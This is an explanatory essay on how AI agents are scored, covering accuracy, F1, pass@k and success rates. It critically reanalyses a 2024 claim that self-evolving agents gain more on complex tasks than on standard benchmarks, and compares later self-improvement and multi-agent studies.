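# Measuring the progress of AI agents: accuracy and F1 scores against complex real-world tasks

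## How language agents are scored, and what accuracy and F1 record

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare different systems and different versions of the same system. The tasks for language models used to be short. The model answered a question, and a program compared its answer with a stored correct one. Developers now also use these models to build agents, which work through a job in many steps, and other benchmarks test agents on longer jobs such as repairing software or changing an airline booking.

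Zhou, Ou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents* that their method, which lets agents rewrite their own prompts and tools, worked better on complex tasks than on benchmarks scored by accuracy or F1. They concluded that the field needs a benchmark of diverse, complex agentic tasks and more robust ways to measure progress. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what accuracy and F1 record.

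### An agent at work on a bug

A language agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave the model GPT-4 Turbo bug reports that users had filed against open-source Python libraries, along with each library's code and a small set of commands. The agent usually began by writing a short script to reproduce the bug, or by searching the code for names that occur in the report. Then it opened a likely file, changed some lines, ran the script again and, depending on the result, edited again or submitted its fix. In one attempt, the file had 3,093 lines, and the agent could see at most 100 at a time. It replaced four lines to add a check that all the powers in an equation were the same.

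The scaffold, or harness, is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11% of 300 bugs with only a plain Linux command line, and 18% with SWE-agent's own search and editing commands. A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most agent benchmarks for conflating the two. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps on one attempt, including every command and reply.

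The bugs come from *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 reported problems from 12 Python code repositories. No person reads the fix. A program applies it to the code and runs two groups of tests: tests that the bug caused to fail, which now have to pass, and tests that passed before, which have to go on passing. One failure in either group and the attempt scores zero. (The 18% is history, by the way. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 problems, models went from 40% to over 80% within one year, according to Anthropic.)

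### Accuracy, exact match and F1

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. When answers are in words, someone has to write a rule for what counts as correct. The strict rule, exact match, requires an answer to be identical to a stored correct answer. *SQuAD* (2016), an early and widely copied test of reading comprehension, relaxes this only by ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

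F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the words in the given answer that also occur in the correct one. Recall R is the share of the words in the correct answer that occur in the given one. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that lies nearer to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*BOS Summary* (2026) still uses this formula, with F1 set to zero when the two answers share no word. Suppose the correct answer is "Barack Obama" and the system gives "President Barack Obama". Two of its three words match, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the correct answer are there, so recall is 1. F1 comes to (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, and exact match is 0. A few other answers to the same question show how the measure behaves:

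| Given answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| President Barack Obama | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Not Barack Obama | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Michelle Obama | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The 44th president of the United States was Barack Obama | 1/4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

So an answer naming the wrong person gets a higher F1 than a correct full sentence, and a flat denial scores the same as a correct answer with a title in front. Most of these errors average out over thousands of questions with short answers, but not all do. *SQuAD* reports that people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on its questions, with mismatches mostly due to harmless extra words. This makes progress harder to measure, because an agent that merely stops writing "President" gains 0.2 in F1 on this question and goes from 0 to 1 on exact match, with no better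 grasp of the facts.

### Three standard benchmarks

Three short-answer tests recur in research on agents. One is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), for which crowd workers wrote about 113,000 questions that mostly require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The answer to one question is the earlier band of a singer who died days before his group's debut album was due, so the reader has to identify the singer in one article and find the band in another. The scores are exact match and F1, averaged over the questions.

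*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collects 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. A model may write out its working, but the grading program measures accuracy from the final answer alone, which the model must put in a marked box. The language models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, while a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 of 20 sampled problems right.

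HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written programming exercises from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. Here comparing texts would be hopeless, since a great many different programs do the same thing. Chen and colleagues checked: programs that failed often resembled the reference solution more closely than programs that worked. So they ran each program against unit tests, small automatic checks of its behaviour, 7.7 per exercise on average. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it they drew n attempts per exercise, counted the c that passed, and averaged this over the exercises:

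$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. When k = 1, the expression reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt works, averaged over the exercises.

### What an agentic benchmark checks

Booking a flight is a simple illustration. Anthropic notes that an agent may end by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agentic benchmark sets multi-step tasks in an environment (a code repository, a copy of a shop's website, an airline's booking system) and typically inspects the state in which the agent leaves it. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of tasks or attempts that end in success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as a sum over the set of tasks T, with a 1 for each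 task whose goal the agent achieved and a 0 for each of the others:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{\tau \in T} \mathbf{1}[\text{goal of } \tau \text{ achieved}]$$

The share of tasks in which an agent achieves the goal is an accuracy, calculated the same way as the share of questions answered correctly. In the SWE-agent experiments, Yang and colleagues use "pass@1" as another name for the share of bugs fixed.

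The method of checking doesn't separate the two families either. HumanEval is a standard benchmark, but its grader runs unit tests, as SWE-bench's does. GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants that need web browsing and other tools, counts as agentic, but Yehudai and colleagues list its metric as answer matching, which MATH also uses. The same questions can also appear in both families, since *AgentProcessBench* (2026) includes HotpotQA among its tasks for tool-using agents. Contrasting "accuracy" with "real-world tasks" is therefore a little misleading, because the families differ in the task and in what counts as success.

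Agentic tasks differ from lists of questions mainly in that an agent's mistakes can affect its later steps. A bad edit in a live environment changes the file that the agent reads next, so errors can build on each other, whereas a wrong answer on a list doesn't change the next question. Scoring also tends to be all-or-nothing for agentic tasks. A near miss on HotpotQA can earn an F1 of 0.8, but a fix that passes all but one of the SWE-bench tests earns nothing.

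Agentic benchmarks also tend to be small, because each task is expensive to build and run. HotpotQA's main test set has 7,405 questions, the bug-fixing subset in the SWE-agent comparison has 300 problems, and *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, has 58 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample and the true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.25/n), or 0.6 percentage points for 7,405 questions, 2.9 for 300 and 6.6 for 58. Based on sample size alone, one would expect scores to vary more on agentic benchmarks than on standard ones.

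### What the final score throws away

Scoring only the end result ignores all the work before it, and agents do much more of that work than models solving MATH problems. Even on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues saw models write coherent, on-topic solutions that scored zero because they ended in a wrong number.

A pass-or-fail score does not record partial progress. *SWE-bench* distinguishes six outcomes for a fix that the computer can apply, including fixes that cure the bug but break something else, cure only part of it, change nothing, or leave the code worse than before. Only a complete cure with no side effects counts as a success, and all the other outcomes score the same. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting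 an entire branch of the code both get a zero. A pass also does not show whether the agent worked out the repair or copied it from the project's later history.

A success rate also omits the number of steps an agent took. *RideWay* describes successful trajectories with superfluous tool calls, superfluous turns of conversation, or both, all of which count equally as successes. Step counts are hard to interpret, though, because hard tasks produce long trajectories. In the SWE-agent experiments, successful runs took a median of 12 steps and failed runs an average of 21. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on the same tasks and found the reverse, with agents that solved a task averaging 44.0 steps and agents that failed it averaging 39.6. On a given task, the more thorough agent seems more likely to succeed.

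Recovery from errors may be the most serious omission from accuracy and F1, because long tasks depend so heavily on it. At least one edit failed in slightly more than half of SWE-agent's runs on the full benchmark. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that fell to 57.2% after a single failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful trajectories, compared with 37% of failed ones. An agent that got better at recovering from errors without finishing more tasks would show no gain in either score.

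A table of success rates also leaves out cost, so a buyer can't judge whether a higher score is worth the money. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo cost an average of $1.67 for each bug it fixed in the 300-problem set. When the same model wrote a fix in one go from a few retrieved files, it cost $0.13 but solved only 2.67% of the problems. The extra spending probably looks worthwhile here.

Solving a task once does not show that a model would solve it again. For the middle-ranking models on *RideWay*, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts was 33 to 39 percentage points higher than the share solved all three times (a measure called pass^3).

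### The claim in two parts

Zhou and colleagues wrote that the success of their method was "more significant and stable on complex real-world tasks" than on standard benchmarks. They were making two independent claims, that the gains on complex tasks are larger and that they are more stable.

Improvement on a complex task can be larger than, smaller than or equal to improvement on a simpler one, depending on the measure. The simplest measure is the gain, the difference in score between two versions of an agent. The better scaffold took GPT-4 Turbo from 11% to 18% of bugs, a gain of 7 points. A hypothetical agent that went from 85% to 92% on a set of short programming exercises would also gain 7 points. Relative to the starting score, however, the bug-fixing agent improved by 64% and the other by 8%. A third measure is the gap closed, the share of the remaining distance to 100% that an agent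 has covered, which is 8% for the bug-fixing agent and 47% for the other. Relative improvement is harder to interpret on rating scales, because on a scale that starts at 1, going from 2 to 4 is not a doubling of anything in particular.

"Stable" has at least three meanings:

- **The same sign across tasks.** The change helps everywhere and hurts nowhere. Zhou and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense when they call rival methods less stable for improving some results and damaging others.
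- **A small spread across tasks.** The change helps by about the same amount everywhere. Gains of 2, 9 and 30 points all have the same sign but fail this test, while changes of −1, 0 and +1 pass it and amount to nothing.
- **A small spread across repeated runs.** Somebody runs the same agent on the same tasks again and gets about the same result.

Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on their 300 bugs. The average score varied little from run to run, but the set of bugs it fixed changed considerably. Evidence that an agent is stable in one sense is therefore not evidence that it is stable in others, and a table with one run per task cannot show how results vary between runs.

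## The 2024 experiment behind the claim

In June 2024, engineers built most language agents by hand, writing the prompts, choosing the tools and arranging the steps. Zhou and colleagues wanted agents to do this work themselves by learning from examples, and they called their method agent symbolic learning. They tried it on three standard benchmarks (HotpotQA, MATH and HumanEval) and on two tasks they considered complex (writing a short passage and programming small games). Both parts of their claim depend on comparing the gains on the benchmarks with the gains on the other two tasks.

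### Training an agent with written criticism

The method imitates the training of neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the error in the output (the loss), works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it (the gradient), and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. In agent symbolic learning, the agent's pipeline of steps takes the place of the network. Each step, called a node, corresponds to a layer, and its prompts and tools correspond to the weights. A language model writes the losses and gradients as text.

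One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent attempts a task. The program stores the input, output, prompts and tool use of every node in the trajectory.
2. A language model reads the trajectory and writes the "loss", which consists of comments on the work and a score. It can see the correct answer if there is one. Otherwise it goes by the task description.
3. Starting at the last node and moving back to the first, a language model writes a "gradient" for each node, meaning a criticism of its prompts and tools. It reads the next node's criticism before writing this one, so it can fault a node for handing over work that the next node can't use.
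4. Three "optimizers", which are also prompted language models, turn the criticisms into edits. One rewrites prompts, another edits, deletes or creates tools, and another adds, deletes or moves nodes.
5. The agent attempts the same task again. If the score in the written loss has dropped, the program restores the old version.

For a pipeline of N nodes, step 3 comes to

$$g_n = \text{LLM}(g_{n+1},\, r_n), \qquad n = N, N-1, \dots, 1$$

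where $g_n$ is the criticism of node n, $r_n$ is the record of what that node did, and $g_{N+1}$ is the written loss.

Suppose an agent writes a passage whose paragraphs are unrelated. The loss might be a description of this flaw, and the gradient might be an explanation that the prompt lacks an instruction to plan. An optimizer might then add a planning node before the writing node. Something like this seems to have happened, since Zhou and colleagues report that the trained agent ended up planning, writing and revising.

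The analogy with neural networks is limited because written criticism does not guarantee improvement. A sufficiently small step against a true gradient is mathematically certain to lower the loss, but a language model may attribute an error to the wrong node or propose an edit that makes performance worse. Step 5 reduces this risk, but it checks only the example the agent has just trained on and relies on a language model to judge the result.

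### The two complex tasks

The writing task comes from *Tree of Thoughts (2023)*, a paper on a prompting method that explores several plans and drafts and keeps the best. The agent receives four random sentences and must write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending with one of those sentences. GPT-4 then grades the passage from 1 to 10.

For software, the agent had to write Flappy Bird, a tank battle, 2048, Snake and a brick breaker from short descriptions. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues had already used these five games in *MetaGPT* (2023) to test a hand-built team of agents that imitates a software company. A program scored 1 if it failed, 2 if it ran, 3 if it largely worked as expected, and 4 if it was flawless.

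### Points, relative gain and gap closed

The fairest comparison is between the trained agent and the same agent before training, which Zhou and colleagues had built with their own earlier framework. The table gives the scores before and after, along with the three measures of improvement. (The paper doesn't state which model wrote the games.)

| Test | Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gap closed |
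|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-3.5 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 7.3 | 19% | 12% |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 4.2 | 8% | 8% |
| MATH (accuracy) | GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 38.8 | 15.0 | 63% | 20% |
| MATH (accuracy) | GPT-4 | 56.0 | 60.7 | 4.7 | 8% | 11% |
| HumanEval (pass@1) | GPT-3.5 | 59.5 | 64.5 | 5.0 | 8% | 12% |
| HumanEval (pass@1) | GPT-4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 0.8 | 1% | 5% |
| Creative writing (1 to 10) | GPT-3.5 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 64% | 47% |
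| Creative writing (1 to 10) | GPT-4 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 23% | 35% |
| Software (1 to 4) | not stated | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 58% | 87.5% |

The raw gains can't be compared directly, because 1.4 points is a large gain on a scale from 1 to 4 but a small one on a scale from 0 to 100. If the short scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, the software gain is 47 points, and the writing gains are 30 with GPT-3.5 and 16 with GPT-4. The largest gain on a standard benchmark is 15 points, for MATH with GPT-3.5. The gains on the complex tasks are therefore all larger, though the gain for writing with GPT-4 is larger by less than a point before rounding.

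Relative gains give a less clear result. MATH with GPT-3.5 improved by 63%, more than software (58%) and about the same as writing with GPT-3.5 (64%). But the writing and software scales start at 1, so it is also reasonable to subtract 1 from their scores, which raises the software gain to 100% and the GPT-3.5 writing gain to 84%. I don't see a good reason to prefer either calculation.

The gap-closed measure avoids this problem because shifting or stretching a scale changes the gain and the distance to the maximum in the same proportion. Every complex result in the table (35% to 87.5%) is higher than every standard one (5% to 20%). This difference is the best evidence for the claim that gains are larger on complex tasks.

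However, the gap closed depends on how demanding the maximum score is. A perfect score on MATH requires solving every competition problem in the test, but a Snake game only has to work to get full marks. The hand-built agents of Hong and colleagues had already scored 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 on the five games in 2023, the same grades as the trained agent. If the scale had a grade 5 for games that people would pay for, and the same games kept their grades, the gap closed would fall from 87.5% to 54%.

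Averaging the grades also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. Before training, the agent scored 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Scoring the games as pass or fail, as most agentic benchmarks do, would give very different gains depending on the pass mark:

| A game passes if it | Before | After | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs (grade 2 or higher) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 points |
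| largely works (grade 3 or higher) | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 60 points |
| is flawless (grade 4) | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80 points |

Benchmarks scored by accuracy can also show large gains. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that builds pipelines of language model calls and optimizes them automatically. It raised GPT-3.5's score from 33% to 82% on a set of mathematical word problems, closing 73% of the gap to 100%, but only from 32% to 46% on HotpotQA, closing 21%. The difference between these two standard benchmarks is larger than many of the differences between standard and complex tasks in the 2024 table.

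*MetaGPT* contains a small experiment of the same kind, in which Hong and colleagues let agents run and correct their own code. This raised the HumanEval score by 4.2 points to 85.9% and the average software grade from 3.67 to 3.75. These gains closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score on HumanEval and 24% on software, so the complex task has no real advantage. But people had to make fewer corrections to the software, 0.83 per project instead of 2.25, an improvement that barely shows in the grades.

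### Other differences between the tests

The 2024 tests differ in many ways besides complexity, so it is hard to tell from them whether complexity makes gains larger.

Zhou and colleagues switched tools off on the standard benchmarks to keep the results comparable with earlier work. An agent answering HotpotQA questions therefore could not look anything up, and rewriting its prompt could not supply facts the model didn't know. The tool optimizer also had nothing to improve. One would expect smaller gains under these conditions, however the answers are scored.

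Some of the HotpotQA gain may come from shorter answers. The instructions for writing the loss include an example question whose expected answer is "BUST", the name of a magazine. A full sentence naming the magazine is correct, but the instructions tell the language model to deduct points and ask for brevity. Cutting the extra words would raise the answer's F1 from about 0.29 to 1 without making the agent any better at finding answers. This would inflate the gains on standard benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the claim by Zhou and colleagues is an artefact.

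A language model grades the writing task, which raises the question of whether its grades are reliable. Random noise probably doesn't explain the gains. *Tree of Thoughts* reports that five GPT-4 grades for the same passage had a standard deviation of about 0.56, which is too small to explain an average gain of 1.4 or 2.7 if the test used many passages. A shared bias is harder to rule out. A language model evaluated each passage during training and GPT-4 graded the test, so the agent may partly have learned to write passages that such models score highly.

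Earlier results for this task also make the gains look less impressive. In a simple loop, GPT-4 reread its passage and, if it wasn't yet perfectly coherent, rewrote it, up to five times. This raised the average grade from 6.19 to 7.67 without any training. The gain of 1.48 is slightly larger than the 1.4 from agent symbolic learning with GPT-4. Since the trained agent had acquired a revision step, revision alone might account for most of its improvement.

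The grades in the two papers don't agree well. The tree-of-thoughts method with GPT-3.5 scored 6.62 in the original experiment and 3.8 when Zhou and colleagues ran it. The scores for plain prompting were much closer, at 4.47 and 4.0. Different model versions or a different implementation could explain the 2.8-point gap for tree of thoughts, but that gap is as large as the biggest writing gain in the table.

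The five games are a very small sample of software, and they resemble each other. Hong and colleagues had graded seven programs in their own comparison, but the 2024 experiment did not include the two that aren't games, a spreadsheet task and a database task. All five games improved, which would happen only once in 32 times if training made no difference and each grade were equally likely to rise or fall. The improvement on these games is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence about software development in general.

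### Were the gains more stable?

If "stable" means that a change helps everywhere, the complex tasks are no more stable than the standard benchmarks. The trained agent beat its starting version with both models on all three standard benchmarks and the writing task, and it also did so on all five games.

The evidence that agent symbolic learning is more stable than its rivals comes from the standard benchmarks. One rival, which has a language model rewrite the prompt in each node separately, scored 4.0 points higher than the untrained agent on HumanEval with GPT-3.5 but 2.7 points lower with GPT-4. DSPy scored 7.2 points higher than the untrained agent on HumanEval with GPT-3.5 but 7.7 points lower with GPT-4, and it scored lower on MATH with both models. Agent symbolic learning avoided these large swings, but DSPy outscored it on HumanEval with GPT-3.5, 66.7 to 64.5.

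Zhou and colleagues did not use DSPy on the complex tasks. They argue that it can't be applied when no equation or code can calculate performance, but this reason seems weak to me.

 

According to Khattab and colleagues, a metric in DSPy can be a whole DSPy program that balances several concerns, and such a program can call a language model, so a GPT-4 grade from 1 to 10 should qualify. The software comparison included no rival optimizer, so the results don't show whether other methods would also have gained more on the complex tasks.

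If "stable" means a small spread across tasks, whether the standard benchmarks or the complex tasks are more stable again depends on the unit. The complex tasks vary more in the gap closed (35% to 87.5%, versus 5% to 20% on the standard benchmarks) but less in relative gains (23% to 64%, versus 1% to 63%).

The paper offers no evidence of stability across repeated runs, because it gives one number per result and no spread. The published HumanEval scores are 85.0% and 85.8%, but a single pass over 164 exercises can't produce either. The nearest possible scores are 84.8% (139 solved), 85.4% (140) and 86.0% (141). The published scores are probably averages over several attempts, or come from a different number of exercises. Either way, the gain of 0.8 points amounts to between one and two exercises. The standard error from sampling 164 exercises, with scores near 85%, is about 2.8 points.

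Later researchers have taken this problem more seriously. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that small improvements claimed from single runs often fall within the natural variation between runs. In *VeRO* (2026), a study of language models that optimize other agents, the researchers ran each configuration four times and measured the standard deviation across rounds of optimization as well as the gain.

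Zhou and colleagues also mention that training worked best from a very simple starting agent, and that performance tended to become unstable when the starting agent was over-engineered. They give no figures, but the observation suggests that the gains depend on the starting agent as well as on the task.

### The recommendation and what came after

Zhou and colleagues concluded from these results that research on agent learning should focus on real-world tasks, and that the new benchmark of "diverse complex agentic tasks" should be designed for agents that learn.

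The recommendation may be right, but larger gains are a poor reason for it, because a test with a lenient grader or a low ceiling also produces them. The 2024 experiment did not measure either of the two conditions that together make a benchmark useful for tracking progress: that the difference between a better and a worse agent is large compared with the variation between runs, and that this difference reflects something people care about.

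In April 2025, the paper's public listing still showed only the version of 26 June 2024, and the project page repeats the claim and the recommendation unchanged. A year after the paper, two of its authors, Wangchunshu Zhou and Yuchen Eleanor Jiang, joined Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2025) in studying agents on GAIA, the benchmark for general-purpose assistants. In *OAgents*, they wrote that measuring progress in agent research "remains very hard". They found that scores often varied considerably between runs and that they could not reproduce published results, even with open-source code. When they reran one open-source agent with a reported score of 55.15%, it scored 49.70%. Some earlier teams had merged the results of several runs and reported them as pass@1. These findings fit poorly with the idea that results on complex tasks are steadier.

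*OAgents* also allows a cleaner test of whether gains grow with difficulty. GAIA has three levels of difficulty and scores all of them by exact match, so the scoring rule stays the same while the tasks get harder. Zhu and colleagues gave their agent better tools for searching the web and reading files, and tested it with six different models. Comparing the easiest level with the hardest gives three different answers:

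| Measure | Models with the larger gain on the hardest level |
|---|---|
| Gain in points | 3 of 6 |
| Relative gain | 5 of 6 |
| Gap closed | 2 of 6 |

Gap closed favoured the complex tasks most clearly in the 2024 experiment but favours them least here, because the agents started much lower on the hardest level and had further to go. Scores on that level move in steps of 3.85 points, which corresponds to 26 questions, so one or two lucky answers could change the count for some models.

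## Later experiments that change an agent and test it on several kinds of task

Agent symbolic learning raised scores more on complex tasks than on standard benchmarks, but the tests also differed in their tools, graders and maximum scores. A better experiment would change one thing about an agent, keep everything else the same, and run both versions on agentic and standard benchmarks. Such experiments seem to be rare, because most studies of improved agents use only one kind of test.

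### One method, both kinds of test

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its method, ACE, adds a growing playbook of written advice to a language model's prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The model attempts a task, draws lessons from the record of that attempt in a second call, and turns the lessons into short entries in a third. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook.

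The agentic benchmark was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email and a file system. The AppWorld score averages the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) completed in full. The two finance tests, FiNER and Formula, were scored by exact match. In FiNER, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 types, and in Formula it does financial calculations. The table shows the results when ACE had access to the correct answers to the training tasks.

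| Model | Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 17.0 | 40% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Finance | 69.1 | 81.9 | 12.8 | 19% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AppWorld | 34.6 | 40.5 | 5.9 | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Finance | 69.1 | 81.2 | 12.1 | 18% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | AppWorld | 54.2 | 60.2 | 6.0 | 11% | 13% |
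| GPT-5.1 | Finance | 73.3 | 82.8 | 9.5 | 13% | 36% |

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the paper's main model, the agentic gain is larger in points than the finance gain. Much of the difference comes from the scenario scores. If only completed tasks count, the AppWorld gain is 14.2 points, close to the 12.8 for finance. The paper's headline figures are also higher for agents (10.6%) than for finance (8.6%), but they are leads over rival methods, not gains over the original agent.

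With the other two models, finance gains more on every measure, and the gap closed favours finance with all three. The finance gains are also steadier from model to model. GPT-5.1 ran only on the easier half of AppWorld, but that doesn't explain the drop, because on that half alone the three models gained about 17, 6 and 6 points. On FiNER they gained 7.6, 7.2 and 7.5. (A fourth model, Llama-3.3-70B, gained only 2.4 there.)

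Learning without correct answers reduces ACE's gains less on AppWorld, the agentic benchmark, than on the finance tasks. Removing the answers cut the finance gains by 4.8, 4.3 and 5.4 points with the three models. On AppWorld, it cut the gain by 2.2 points with DeepSeek and 1.1 with GPT-OSS, but raised it by 1.1 with GPT-5.1. When DeepSeek updated its playbook during the test, again without answers, its FiNER score ended 3.4 points below where it started, while its AppWorld score rose by 17.1.

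The likely reason is that a crashed program gives the agent feedback even without an answer key, whereas a wrong label on a financial figure produces no error message. This is good evidence for a version of the claim by Zhou and colleagues that gains from self-improvement may be more dependable on tasks where the environment reacts to mistakes. But it concerns how the agent learns, and a question-answering test could provide similar feedback by letting the agent run code or check a source.

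Even on AppWorld, gains can disappear in a single update. Zhang and colleagues observed a rival method that built up 18,282 tokens (word fragments) of advice and reached a score of 66.7. At the next update, the language model rewrote the advice in 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 of an agent with no advice.

For both kinds of test, Zhang and colleagues also picked applications that they expected to benefit most from long, detailed advice. They note that tasks like HotpotQA often benefit more from brief instructions. On DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis scored by accuracy, DeepSeek improved from 75.2% to 90.2%. That gain of 15 points is nearly as large as the one on AppWorld and closes 60% of the gap to 100%. The gain would probably have been much smaller on a test like HotpotQA, even with the same scoring rule.

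*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) gives a clearer example of small gains on standard tests. Its agent edits its own code, but this led to little improvement on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The agent could pass questions to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, which on its own scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. The whole system averaged 76%, so the scaffold was lowering the scores. In many runs the main agent handed the problem to o3-mini, and the researchers suspect that the reasoning aids it added interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning. Improving a scaffold can't raise scores much on a test where the model does best without one.

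*Meta-Harness* (2026) also covers both kinds of task, using scaffolds that a coding agent designed automatically. On competition mathematics, retrieving relevant material raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that had played no part in the design. On TerminalBench-2, a set of command-line tasks, the new scaffold with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%, which is 2.1 points above Goose, the best rival agent, and 7.8 points above the simpler Mini-SWE-Agent. The agentic gain is smaller than the mathematics gain when measured against Goose, but larger when measured against Mini-SWE-Agent. The comparison with Mini-SWE-Agent is probably fairer, because the mathematics gain is measured against the easiest baseline, a model with no retrieval.

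### Agents that train on their own attempts

In an early study, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks* (2024), Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues trained an open model on its own attempts at the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a map service and other websites. They first discarded attempts in which the model gave up or the website returned an error. About 43% of the remaining 58 attempts were correct, up from 7% before filtering. They also had the model invent new tasks and solutions for further training.

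The best version completed 76 tasks instead of 58, a relative gain of 31%. Patel and colleagues also grouped the tasks into 136 capabilities, such as finding a driving time, and gave credit for a capability if the agent completed at least one non-trivial task that needed it. The number of credited capabilities rose from 21 to 26, a relative gain of 24%.

These percentages make the gains look larger than they are. An agent that simply declares every task impossible gets 38 of the 812 right. The 31% gain closes only 2.4% of the gap to a perfect score. The model had also practised on the tasks later used to test it, although without seeing the answers.

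The improvement was not steady either. When Patel and colleagues put one of their trained versions through a second round, its completed tasks fell from 72 to 68 and its capabilities from 26 to 23. The second round produced more training examples, but a larger share of them were failures.

More recent methods can keep improving an agent for longer. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) trains a coding agent using skills extracted from its own trajectories. On SWE-bench Verified, its gain over the starting agent grew from 3.6 points after one round to 5.8 and then 7.8. R-Zero, a rival method that rewards answers that agree with a majority vote, gained 0.6 points after one round but later fell 0.8 below its starting score. Both were tested on the same benchmark, so Socratic-SWE's steadier improvement must have come from its method.

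*Socratic-SWE* also reports results after three rounds on four agentic benchmarks, two of which are other sets of bug-fixing tasks.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.6 | 50.4 | 7.8 | 18% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 29.7 | 36.7 | 7.0 | 24% | 10% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 17.2 | 22.9 | 5.6 | 33% | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 45% | 5% |

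Here too, the answer depends on the measure used. As the starting score falls, the gain in points and the gap closed shrink at every step, while the relative gain grows.

### Teams of agents

Another popular change is to replace one agent with several. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six agentic benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. A centralized team has a coordinator, the members of a decentralized team discuss the problem with each other, and a hybrid team combines coordination and discussion. The researchers kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same, and used up to nine models per benchmark.

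| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | bug fixing | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

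The changes are relative to the single agent and averaged over the models. Across all six benchmarks and four team designs, the average change is −0.3%, but the results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 37.5%.

The trajectories explain the two extremes. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials onto the grid and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the last agent did necessary work. Financial analysis divides more naturally. One agent can read the news while another goes through regulatory filings and a third considers the effects on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings.

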